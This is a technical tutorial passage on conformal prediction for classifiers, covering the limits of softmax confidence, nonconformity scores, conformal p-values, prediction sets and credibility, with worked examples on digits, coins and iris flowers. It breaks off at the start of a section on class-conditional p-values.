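# Conformal prediction and hypothesis tests for combining classifiers and rejecting unsupported inputs

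## Why a classifier's own score does not show whether an input is supported

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for judging how well a new case fits a set of known cases. Researchers use it mostly with classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or a set of blood values, one label from a fixed list. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a p-value for each label, which is lower the more unusual the input would be if that label were correct. If every label gets a low p-value, the training data don't adequately support any of them. The input is then unsupported, and the user can decline to classify it.

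Most classifiers already put out a number that looks like a measure of trust. It comes about as follows. Engineers feed a neural network many examples with known labels and adjust its internal weights until its answers mostly match. For a new input the network computes one raw score, or logit, per label. Raw scores can have any size and either sign. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers. With m labels and raw scores z₁ to zₘ, the softmax value of label k is

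pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ)).

If a classifier gives three labels raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Softmax divides each exponential by this total, giving 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division makes the values sum to 1. This holds for any input, because the formula does not refer to the training data.

If all three raw scores drop by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the softmax values are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Uniformly low raw scores might have been a sign that the input resembles nothing in training, but softmax keeps only the relative differences between scores, as *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives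 an example of two clearly different sets of raw scores with the same top softmax value, 0.70. The labels also don't include "none of the above", and *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the classifier must therefore assign every input to a class, however anomalous the input is.

For a large family of networks, the highest softmax value approaches 1 as an input moves far from the training data, so the values do not even out at, say, 0.1 for each of ten labels. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function plus a constant.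 As an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor t, it eventually stays inside one region, where each raw score is a straight line in t. The score with the largest slope exceeds the others by an ever larger margin, so its softmax value tends to 1. With two labels and raw scores 0.5t and 0.1t + 1, the top softmax value is 0.73 at t = 5, 0.95 at t = 10 and 0.9999 at t = 25.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two labels have identical slopes in any region. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance to training examples, by contrast give nearly equal values to all labels when the input is far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*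 (2023) proves that adding one class to the network is enough to prevent arbitrarily high confidence on such inputs.

The softmax value does carry some information about whether an input is supported. In one of the tests that Hein and colleagues ran, a digit classifier's top softmax value averaged 0.99 on digits and 0.82 on letters. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), which deals with video clips, reports that ordinary classifiers with better accuracy on known classes are also better at telling known classes from unknown ones. But whether 0.82 is low depends on the values the same network produces for genuine digits, and the softmax calculation does not include that comparison.

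### Ambiguous inputs and unsupported inputs

A handwritten 4 with its top almost closed could pass for a 9. For a digit classifier trained on many 4s and 9s, this input is ambiguous because it resembles both. The letter K would be an unsupported input for the same classifier, because the training data contain no letters.

A softmax output of 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9" could come from either the sloppy digit or the K. "4 or 9" is a correct and useful answer for the sloppy digit, but any digit is wrong for the K, so the classifier should give no answer. The K could also produce 0.97 for a single digit, in which case the output would give no sign of uncertainty.

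Doubt about the sloppy digit is called aleatoric uncertainty, and doubt about the K is called epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty in the true distribution being predicted, and epistemic uncertainty as any uncertainty that stems from suboptimal training or configuration of the model. Training the classifier on examples of letters would fix its trouble with the K. However many 4s and 9s were added, they would not settle which digit the writer of the sloppy one meant. That requires a better input, such as the rest of the postcode.

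*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a softmax layer can learn intermediate values where classes overlap, but nothing in the layer itself lowers its confidence far from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) lists recent papers that detect inputs unlike the training data by low softmax confidence or by the spread of the softmax values, and finds that none of them examines whether ambiguous inputs affect the result. It introduces Ambiguous-MNIST to show this problem, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images that each blend two digits. A detector that flags every input with low softmax confidence will flag these blends along with images unlike the training data, although the blends lie between two familiar classes.

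Many papers discuss out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. These largely overlap with unsupported inputs, but not completely. A clear 4 from an unfamiliar scanner is out-of-distribution but may still be easy to support, while a badly mangled digit from the original source may not be. Some cases, such as whether a character is a capital O or a zero, can't be settled from the pixels by any method.

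### Hypothesis tests

A hypothesis test is a standard procedure for deciding whether an observation is too unusual to attribute to chance. It starts from a null hypothesis, a claim about how the data arose. For example, the null hypothesis might be that a coin is fair, when we suspect that it favours heads. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If 20 tosses give 15 heads, the p-value is 0.021, the probability that a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses.

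The tester fixes a significance level ε, often 0.05, before looking at the data, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is at most ε (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*). If the hypothesis is true, the tester rejects it with probability at most ε, a property called validity. At ε = 0.05, the tester rejects fairness after 15 heads but does not reject it after 14, where the p-value is 0.058.

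The test can make two kinds of error. A false rejection, or type I error, is rejecting a true hypothesis, which happens here in 2.1% of runs with a fair coin. A missed detection, or type II error, is keeping a false hypothesis. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the test misses it in 58% of runs because fewer than 15 tosses land heads. The tester can cap the rate of false rejections by choosing ε, without knowing anything about loaded coins, but this doesn't cap the rate of missed detections, which depends on how loaded the coin is and how many times it is tossed.

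For the digit classifier, the null hypothesis is that the new image, with a proposed label attached, comes from the same distribution as the known examples. The test makes an error if it rejects every label for a genuine digit, or if it leaves any label unrejected for a letter such as K, which is then accepted as a digit. Capping false rejections at 5% does not limit how many letters are accepted.

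A small p-value means that either the null hypothesis is false or something rare has happened. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If ten of 1,000 coins land heads 70% of the time and the rest are fair, the test above rejects about 20 fair coins and about four loaded ones. Roughly five in six of the rejected coins are therefore fair, even though each had a p-value below 0.05. Likewise, if a classifier rarely receives foreign inputs, most of its alarms may be false. A large p-value also proves little. If the label "4" has a p-value of 0.6, the image is unremarkable among known examples by the chosen measure, but this does not mean there is a 60% chance that it shows a 4.

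Unlike softmax values, the p-values of the ten labels do not have to sum to 1. This allows all ten to be low for the K and two to be high for the sloppy digit, as one would want.

### Exchangeability

The coin test works because assuming that the coin is fair fixes the probability of every outcome. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of handwritten digits, but conformal prediction needs only a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that the examples, including the new one, are equally likely to have come in any order.

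The cards in a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. If the cards are numbered 1 to 100 and dealt out, the last card is one of the five highest with probability 5/100. The same holds for any other numbers, as long as no two are equal, because only the ranks matter. A conformal p-value is a rank of this kind, where each card stands for an example and its number measures how strange that example looks. If the examples are exchangeable, the new one is among the strangest 5% with probability 5%, whatever the distribution of the data and the measure of strangeness.

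Machine learning papers more often assume that the examples are independent draws from one source (IID, for "independent and identically distributed"). IID examples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples can depend on each other. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, but the first card is an ace with probability 4/52, and if it is, the second is an ace with probability only 3/51. Shafer and Vovk give three examples with two coin tosses.

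| How the two tosses arise | Both heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses, each heads with probability 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One of two coins, picked at random and tossed twice; one favours heads at 0.9, the other tails at 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Tosses that tend to differ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

All three rows are exchangeable, because "heads, tails" is as likely as "tails, heads" in each. Only the top row has independent tosses. The middle row is a mixture of independent cases, but the bottom row is not.

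De Finetti's theorem states that every exchangeable infinite sequence is a mixture of sequences, each drawn independently from a single source. For infinite sequences, no test can therefore reject exchangeability without also rejecting independent draws from a single source, or the reverse. For finite data, the two assumptions can differ widely. In *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, Vovk (2025) gives the example of the numbers 1 to N in random order, which is an exchangeable sequence. For N = 7, independent draws from any single source produce all seven numbers once each with probability at most 7!/7⁷, about 0.6%.

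Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable, which is weaker than assuming independent draws, but this loses little in ordinary prediction. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) reports that any method valid for independent draws has a conformal counterpart that gives similar answers, except on data that look untypical of independent draws. That exception includes foreign inputs. Vovk distinguishes prediction proper, where the true label fits and the false ones do not, from anomaly detection, where all labels can be expected to fit badly, and says the difference between the two assumptions may well show up in anomaly detection.

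In practice, the weak point is usually the assumption that the new input is exchangeable with the stored data. Anyone can make a stored data set exchangeable by shuffling it, but the new input arrives later and cannot be shuffled in. An old objection to this assumption still applies. Vovk recalls Leibniz's argument to Jacob Bernoulli that causes, and therefore probabilities, do not stay constant.

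### Where conformal prediction came from

Conformal prediction grew out of conversations between Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the summer of 1996. In a lecture that year, Gammerman complained that a classifier's boundary gives a black-and-white picture, and asked for shades of grey between a clear 2 and a clear 7. Gammerman (2025) republished the lecture with remarks in *Machine Learning*. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) presented an early form of the method. Conformal prediction proper dates from 1999, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the full theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

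The 1998 version used Vapnik's support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary is determined by a few training examples, called support vectors. The program fitted the machine twice, with the new image labelled first as a 2 and then as a 7. If the examples are exchangeable and 5% of them are support vectors, the new image has a 5% chance of being one, so a label that makes it one is suspect. Gammerman and colleagues reported two numbers, a confidence, which is high when the other label is suspect, and a "possibility", which is low when both labels are. They trained on 800 postal digits and tested on 100. The possibility was 1 for 93 images, all of which the machine classified correctly. It averaged 0.09 on a group of six, which included the machine's only error. Confidence was about the same in both groups, averaging 0.91 in the group of six and 0.90 in the group of 93. One error is weak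 evidence, but the method already measured whether any label fits separately from which label fits better.

Applying the idea to current networks leaves three questions open. The first is how to score strangeness. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score will miss most unsupported inputs. The second is how to combine the p-values of several models, or of several layers of one network, without losing the guarantee. The third is how low the p-values must be, across all labels, to justify refusing an answer.

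## Nonconformity scores

A nonconformity score measures how strange an example looks beside other examples, with higher scores meaning stranger. An example is an input together with a label, so the same image has one score as a 4 and another as a 9. The function A(B, z) computes the score, a real number, from a labelled example z = (x, y) and a bag B of other labelled examples. A bag is an unordered collection that may contain the same item more than once. *Combination of inductive mondrian conformal predictors* (Toccaceli and Gammerman, 2018) gives a default method that works with any classifier, which is to train it on the bag, measure how well its output for x agrees with the label y, and negate the result.

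Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classification with Reject Option* that the score alone does not show how unusual an example is. A score of 13 might be unusual under one formula and ordinary under another. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so if p is a classifier's probability for the proposed label, 1 − p, −p and 1/p are interchangeable scores.

The order of the examples in the bag must not affect the score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows where the guarantee depends on this. If the score function ignores order, reordering the examples reorders their scores in the same way without changing the values. Exchangeable examples then have exchangeable scores, and if no two scores are equal, the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank.

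A function that uses the order of the examples can easily violate this condition. Suppose a rule gives a score of 1 to the last example and 0 to all the others. The new example always comes last, so it always has the highest score. With 100 examples, a test at ε = 0.05 then rejects the true label every time. A neural network that trains on its examples in order of arrival may violate the condition more mildly, because the latest examples can have more influence on the weights.

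### Four scores

For a classifier with softmax outputs, the simplest score is one minus the softmax value of the proposed label, α = 1 − p_y. The softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example give scores of 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91. This score ignores how the remaining softmax total is divided among the other labels. *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification* (Melki, Diallo and colleagues, 2024) compares six outputs that all give a label the value 0.10 but divide the remainder differently. One minus softmax is 0.90 for all six, while a margin score, the highest value among the other labels minus the label's own value, ranges from 0.02 to 0.60.

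The other three scores are easier to follow on real data. Shafer and Vovk take 24 iris flowers, 15 of the species *setosa* and nine *versicolor*, and use only the length of the sepal, the leaf-like part beneath the petals. The *setosa* sepals measure 4.4 to 5.5 cm. The *versicolor* sepals measure 5.7 to 6.7 cm, except for one of 5.0 cm. A 25th flower, whose true species is *versicolor*, has a sepal of 6.8 cm, the longest in the sample.

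For a support vector machine, the signed margin score is α = −y·d(x). Here d(x) is the distance of x from the boundary between the two labels, positive on one side and negative on the other, and y is +1 for the label on the positive side and −1 for the other. In the flower data, the boundary is at 5.6 cm, midway between 5.5 and 5.7. The new flower is 1.2 cm beyond it on the *versicolor* side, so it scores −1.2 as a *versicolor* and +1.2 as a *setosa*.

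The nearest-neighbour ratio divides the distance to the nearest example with the proposed label by the distance to the nearest example with any other label. The new flower is 0.1 cm from the nearest *versicolor* and 1.3 cm from the nearest *setosa*, so it scores 0.1/1.3 = 0.077 as a *versicolor* and 1.3/0.1 = 13 as a *setosa*.

The last score ignores the label. It can be the distance to the nearest known example, whatever its label, or the negative of the estimated data density at x. The new flower is 0.1 cm from its nearest neighbour, so its distance score is 0.1 under both labels. Such a score can show whether the flower resembles any known example, but not which species it is.

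A common compromise is to score an example by its distance to the average of the examples with the proposed label. Shafer and Vovk include the new flower when averaging each species and obtain distances of 0.7 for *versicolor* and 1.74 for *setosa*. For images, researchers usually measure such distances between a network's internal features, from one or more layers, because distances between raw pixels mean little.

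### Full and split conformal prediction

A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. If it were trained only on the known examples, a new example would tend to look strange compared with them, even with the right label. Full conformal prediction, also called transductive, avoids this by training on the new example too. Since the new example's label is unknown, the procedure tries every label. For each label y, it adds (x, y) to the bag, fits the model to the enlarged bag, scores every example and ranks the new one. When y is the true label, the new example has been treated the same way as the others, which is enough for the guarantee to hold. The results for false labels affect only efficiency.

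A problem with ten labels requires ten model fits for each new input. Toccaceli and Gammerman describe a version that scores each example with a model fitted to all the others. With 1,000 known examples and ten labels, this version requires 10,010 fits per input. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) calls this leave-one-out approach infeasible for all but very small data sets.

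Split conformal prediction, also called inductive conformal prediction, fits the model only once. The user holds out a calibration set, trains the model on the rest of the data, and uses the trained model to score the calibration examples and every later input. The condition about order holds because the score is a fixed function that does not depend on the calibration set. Only the calibration examples and the new input have to be exchangeable, and Toccaceli, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2016) note in *Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction* that the training examples do not have to be exchangeable with them.

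Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for training and calibration. A user who splits 2,000 labelled examples in half trains the model on 1,000 and ranks the new score against the scores of the other 1,000, whereas full conformal prediction uses all 2,000 for both. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) notes that splitting therefore loses efficiency when data are scarce. Cross-conformal prediction can reduce this loss, but Toccaceli and Gammerman warn that its validity is weaker.

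Splitting is faster, and it also gives users more assurance about the particular data set they have. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the data sets a user might have drawn. For split conformal prediction with independent draws and no tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the error rate across calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. For full conformal prediction, they construct a score for which, with probability close to ε, the user draws a data set that leads to an error on practically every later input. The score is contrived, but it rules out a general guarantee about the error rate for a particular data set under full conformal prediction.

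### Useless scores and distant inputs

Suppose the score is 7 for every example. Then every known example is at least as strange as the new one, so the p-value is 1 for every label and the test never rejects any label. Now suppose the score is a random number. The test then rejects each label, true or false, with probability at most ε. With ten labels, ε = 0.05 and a large calibration set, it keeps about 9.5 labels on average, whether the image shows a 4 or the letter K.

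Both scores are valid, but neither is useful. Validity comes from the ranking, but the power to detect unsupported inputs depends entirely on the choice of score. Even a sensible score can lack that power if it measures a kind of strangeness that unsupported inputs don't have.

A flower with a 20 cm sepal would resemble nothing in the sample, so it should look strange as either species. The table gives the share of the 25 scores that are at least as high as the new flower's, for both the real 6.8 cm flower and this imaginary one. Shafer and Vovk report the real flower's shares for the ratio and the species average, and the other entries follow from the same data.

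| Score | 6.8 cm as *versicolor* | 6.8 cm as *setosa* | 20 cm as *versicolor* | 20 cm as *setosa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed margin | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Distance to the species average | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Distance to the nearest flower of any species | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

By the signed margin, the 20 cm flower is a more typical *versicolor* than any known flower. It lies 14.4 cm beyond the boundary on the correct side, so its score is −14.4, and a longer sepal would lower the score further. One minus softmax has the same flaw if the classifier's raw scores are linear in sepal length and cross at 5.6 cm, because the softmax value then rises steadily with distance from the boundary. Hein and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks describes the same behaviour in many dimensions.

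Both distance scores give 0.04 under each label, the lowest share possible with 25 scores. The nearest-neighbour ratio gives a share in between. As the sepal gets longer, the distances to both species grow and their ratio approaches 1 under either label. Ratios near 1 are rare in this sample, so the flower still looks fairly strange. If the species overlapped heavily, many known flowers would have ratios near 1 and the 20 cm flower would not be rejected.

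Card and colleagues built a distance score for neural networks. Their network maps each input to a point h in a feature space, and the score for label y is minus the sum of exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²) over the training examples i with that label. A training example at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the sum, one at distance 1 contributes 0.37, and one at distance 5 contributes almost nothing. For every label, an input far from all the training examples scores close to zero, which is the highest possible score.

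On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Card and colleagues found that the error rate was at or slightly above the chosen level with both the distance score and a score based on probabilities. The distance score was slightly less efficient, leaving more images with several labels and more with none. That seems a small loss in exchange for low p-values on distant inputs. But the method works only if the network places unfamiliar inputs far from the training data. If the network gives the letter K nearly the same features as some digit, distances computed from those features will not separate the two.

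### Choosing a score for classification

The choice of score makes a large difference even on familiar inputs. Toccaceli and colleagues predicted whether chemical compounds were active in a laboratory test, using data in which only 1.2% of compounds were active. At ε = 0.01, a score from a simple probability model (naive Bayes) gave a single label to about 330 of 10,000 test compounds, compared with about 510 for a ratio using three nearest neighbours and about 1,280 for the best support vector machine. In each case, the other compounds kept both labels.

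*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) compared scores on three image collections with four networks. It measured the average number of labels left over values of ε from 0.001 up to the network's own error rate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the ResNet-50 network left 2.8 labels when the score was the distance to the class average in feature space, and 6.7 when it was APS (adaptive prediction sets), a popular score that adds up the softmax values from the highest down to the proposed label. Distance to the class average, in whichever space suited the network, left the fewest labels in ten of the twelve combinations of network and collection. The exceptions were two networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, where the best score estimated how far the features would have to move to produce the proposed label.

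Boman kept the settings for APS and its variants fixed throughout, so better tuning might narrow the gap. All the test images belonged to known classes, so the benchmark measures how well a score excludes false labels for supported inputs. It does not rank detectors of unsupported inputs. The same applies to methods that train the classifier to leave fewer labels in the prediction set, such as the one in *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025).

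Anyone who compares scores in this way should use separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that choosing the better of two models by their errors on the calibration set invalidates the guarantee, even if each model would have been valid alone.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) try to recover the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. They use the free energy, F(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)), where z₁, …, zₘ are the raw scores. For raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, F is −2.41. If all three drop by ten, the softmax values stay the same but F rises to 7.59. In one pair of CIFAR-100 images, the top softmax values were 1.0 and 0.998, although the network ranked the true label 1st for the first image and 27th for the second. The values of −F were 32.5 and 14.1.

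Their method multiplies an existing score by log(1 + exp(−F(x))), a factor that is large for familiar inputs and close to zero for unfamiliar ones. They calibrated a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on photographs of places, which belong to none of its classes. At ε = 0.1, the APS prediction sets for these photographs averaged 6.2 labels without the factor and 86.8 with it. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images the average stayed at 3.2. For two variants of APS that penalise low-ranked labels, the average on the photographs of places rose much less, from about 3.7 labels to 5.5.

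An answer of 87 labels out of 100 is a clear warning, but a user who rejects inputs only when every p-value is low would still accept the photographs. The factor shrinks the score of every label, so an unfamiliar input gets high p-values for nearly all of them. To make this test reject unfamiliar inputs, one would have to use the energy to raise their scores instead. The simplest way is to use F(x) itself as a score that ignores the label, since it is already higher for unfamiliar inputs.

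## Conformal p-values, prediction sets, confidence and credibility

The conformal p-value turns a nonconformity score into a rank among the scores of known examples.

Suppose a classifier can assign only the labels 4, 7 and 9. Its calibration set holds 19 labelled images, and the score is the distance between an image's features and the average features of the proposed digit. The 19 calibration scores, each computed with the image's true label, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9. There are three new images. Input A is a clear 4, input B is a sloppy digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and input C is the letter K.

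With n calibration examples, the p-value of label y for a new input is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

Input A scores 0.65 as a 4. Thirteen calibration scores, from 0.7 to 1.9, are at least that large, so the p-value for 4 is (1 + 13)/20 = 0.70. It scores 2.4 as a 9, above every calibration score, so the p-value for 9 is (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05.

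| Input | Score as 4 | Score as 9 | Score as 7 | p(4) | p(9) | p(7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear 4) | 0.65 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B (4 or 9) | 0.85 | 1.05 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| C (letter K) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Some papers, including several of Vovk's, instead use conformity scores, where higher means more typical. The p-value is then based on the number of calibration scores no larger than the new one, which is equivalent.

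### Why the p-value is valid

If the examples are exchangeable, the proposed label is the true one and no two of the 20 scores are equal, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) takes this fact as the starting point of the method. If the new score is the k-th highest, exactly k scores, including itself, are at least as large, so the p-value is k/20. Each of the values 0.05, 0.10, …, 1 therefore has probability 1/20.

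For general n, the p-value is at most ε when k is at most ε(n + 1). This happens with probability ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), which is never more than ε. With 19 calibration scores, the probability is 0.05 at ε = 0.05 and still 0.05 at ε = 0.08, because 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 rounds down to 1.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new example itself. Without it, the p-value would be 0 whenever the new score was the highest, which happens for the true label one time in 20. A user who chose ε = 0.01 would then reject the true label 5% of the time.

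*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* derives the same result from permutation tests, which are much older. Such a test puts the 20 examples in every possible order and finds the fraction of orders in which the last example scores at least as high as the new one. Each example comes last in 19! orders, so this fraction equals the fraction of examples that score at least as high as the new one, which is the conformal p-value.

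The proof covers only the true label. The p-values for false labels can have any distribution, and a good score pushes them towards 0. In Toccaceli and Gammerman's data on chemical compounds, p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 only when the proposed label was correct.

### The floor, ties and smoothing

No p-value can fall below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.05 in the example. The K's score for the label 9 is 3.8, but a score of 3,800 would give the same p-value. A user needs at least 99 calibration examples to reject anything at ε = 0.01, and at least 999 at ε = 0.001.

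With 19 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so at ε = 0.05 it matters whether the test rejects a label whose p-value equals ε. *Conformal Rule-Based Multi-label Classification* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and Loza Mencia, 2020) rejects a label only when its p-value is strictly below ε, so it would never reject any label in this case. The rule used here rejects at p ≤ ε and is just as valid.

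Equal scores make p-values larger, so the test stays valid but rejects fewer labels. Suppose the three highest of the 20 scores are equal. An example with one of these scores gets a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15, so no example can get 0.05 or 0.10, and a test at ε = 0.10 never rejects a true label. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) proves validity with ties by grouping equal scores. The true label's score falls into each group with probability equal to that group's share of the scores, and its p-value is the combined share of its own group and all groups with higher scores.

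Smoothing removes the waste by breaking ties at random. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, draw a random number τ between 0 and 1 and use

p(y) = (number of strictly larger scores + τ × number of equal scores) / (n + 1),

where the equal scores include the new one. The p-value of a true label is then exactly uniform between 0 and 1, and the test rejects it with probability exactly ε. *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty* (2024) gives a proof that allows for ties.

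For input A as a 4, the smoothed p-value is (13 + τ)/20, which is between 0.65 and 0.70. For the K, it is between 0 and 0.05 under each label. Smoothing therefore also removes the floor, but it adds no evidence. At ε = 0.01, the smoothed test rejects the K's labels when τ is at most 0.2, which happens one time in five. The outcome depends on the random number, so two runs on the same image can give different answers. The p-values below are unsmoothed.

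### Prediction sets

The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above ε. At ε = 0.05, the set is {4} for input A, {4, 9} for input B, and empty for input C.

A prediction set excludes the true label only if that label's p-value is at most ε, which happens with probability at most ε. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, a property known as coverage. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows that if no scores are equal, coverage is at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1). It therefore exceeds 1 − ε by at most five percentage points with 19 calibration examples, and by at most 0.1 with 999.

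Programs usually compare scores with a threshold instead of computing p-values. They sort the calibration scores from low to high, use the score at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, and keep every label whose score is no higher. At ε = 0.05 this is position 19, so the threshold is 1.9, and the three sets are the same as before.

Choosing the lowest threshold with an error rate of at most ε on the calibration set is slightly too lenient. At ε = 0.06, this rule allows one error in 19 (5.3%) and gives a threshold of 1.8. But a new score is equally likely to take any of 20 ranks, and it exceeds 1.8 if it takes either of the top two, so the true error rate is 10%. The correct threshold is still 1.9.

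In conformal prediction, the user fixes the degree of doubt, ε, and the prediction adjusts to it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts this with most methods for measuring uncertainty, which start from a prediction and attach a degree of doubt to it. Raising ε can remove labels from the prediction set but never add them. Input B keeps all three labels for ε below 0.05, {4, 9} from 0.05 up to 0.50, {4} from 0.50 up to 0.60, and no labels from 0.60 on.

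The rate ε applies to all prediction sets together. The error rate varies with set size, because a set with every label is always right and an empty set is always wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticise earlier papers for using incorrect error rates for sets with a single label. Suppose a classifier with two labels processes 1,000 inputs at ε = 0.05 and makes 50 errors. If 600 inputs get both labels and none get an empty set, all 50 errors fall among the 400 inputs with a single label, giving those inputs an error rate of 12.5%.

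The coverage guarantee also assumes that the true label is on the list, so it does not apply to input C. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes that existing methods tacitly assume every label has already been seen, and that their coverage can fall short when new labels appear. It adds a p-value for the hypothesis that the input has a new label, and links this p-value to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on estimating how often unseen species will appear.

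### Confidence and credibility

When a user needs one label instead of a set, the natural choice is the label with the largest p-value. Its credibility is that p-value, and its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

| Input | Prediction set at ε = 0.05 | Best label | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear 4) | {4} | 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B (4 or 9) | {4, 9} | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
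| C (letter K) | empty | three-way tie | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The K gets the same confidence as the clear 4, although no label fits it. Confidence depends only on how badly the second-best label fits, and it fits badly in both cases. Only credibility distinguishes the two inputs. A user who looked at confidence alone would trust input C and doubt input B.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues define credibility and confidence through the prediction set. Credibility is the smallest ε at which the set is empty, and confidence is the largest value of 1 − ε at which the set has exactly one label. For input B, these are 0.60 and 0.50, as in the table. The set for input C shrinks from three labels to none at ε = 0.05, so it never has exactly one label, and this definition strictly gives the K no confidence at all. That seems more sensible than the 0.95 given by the usual formula, which uses the second-largest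 p-value.

A genuine digit rarely has low credibility, because its credibility is at least the p-value of its true label, and that p-value is at most ε with probability at most ε. Vovk and colleagues describe low credibility as a warning that the input is unusual. Since the method limits how often genuine inputs trigger this warning, they prefer, other things being equal, a score that produces more warnings. A rule for rejecting inputs can use this limit directly.

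Middling credibility values are normal. *Cross-conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) applied split conformal prediction to Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages labelled as spam or ordinary email, and reported average confidence of 99.2% and average credibility of only 50.7%. When the classifier is good, the largest p-value nearly always belongs to the true label. The p-values of true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so average credibility is about one half. A credibility of 0.01 is therefore cause for concern, but 0.3 is not.

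With two labels, confidence and credibility contain all the information in the p-values, but with three or more they reflect only the two largest. For example, p-values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05 give a confidence of 0.50 and a credibility of 0.60, as do p-values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. At ε = 0.05, however, the prediction set has two labels in the first case and three in the second.

### A p-value is not the probability of a label

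Unlike probabilities, p-values need not sum to 1. The p-values sum to 0.80 for input A, 1.15 for input B and 0.15 for input C.

Input A's p-value of 0.70 for the label "4" does not mean there is a 70% chance that A is a 4. Among a thousand genuine 4s, the p-values for that label might range from 0.05 to 1, even though the label is correct every time.

The formula has no term for how common a label is. Suppose 4s are 19 times as common as 9s in the incoming post, and a 4 is as likely as a 9 to be written like input B. Then input B is a 4 with probability 0.95, yet its p-values are 0.60 and 0.50. A label's frequency can still affect the score, for example if the score comes from a classifier trained mostly on 4s.

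*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) argues that a conformal predictor natively produces sets, and that converting them into a single probability distribution requires an extra step that can be done in more than one way. Sets made in this way contain the true label at least 95% of the time, but for input B this guarantee does not determine how to divide that 95% between "4" and "9".

### Class-conditional p-values

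The procedure so far ranks each new score against the whole calibration set, which can fail badly for a rare class. If 5% of inputs belong to the rare class, a method whose prediction sets omit the true label for all of them but include it for every other input still has 95% coverage.

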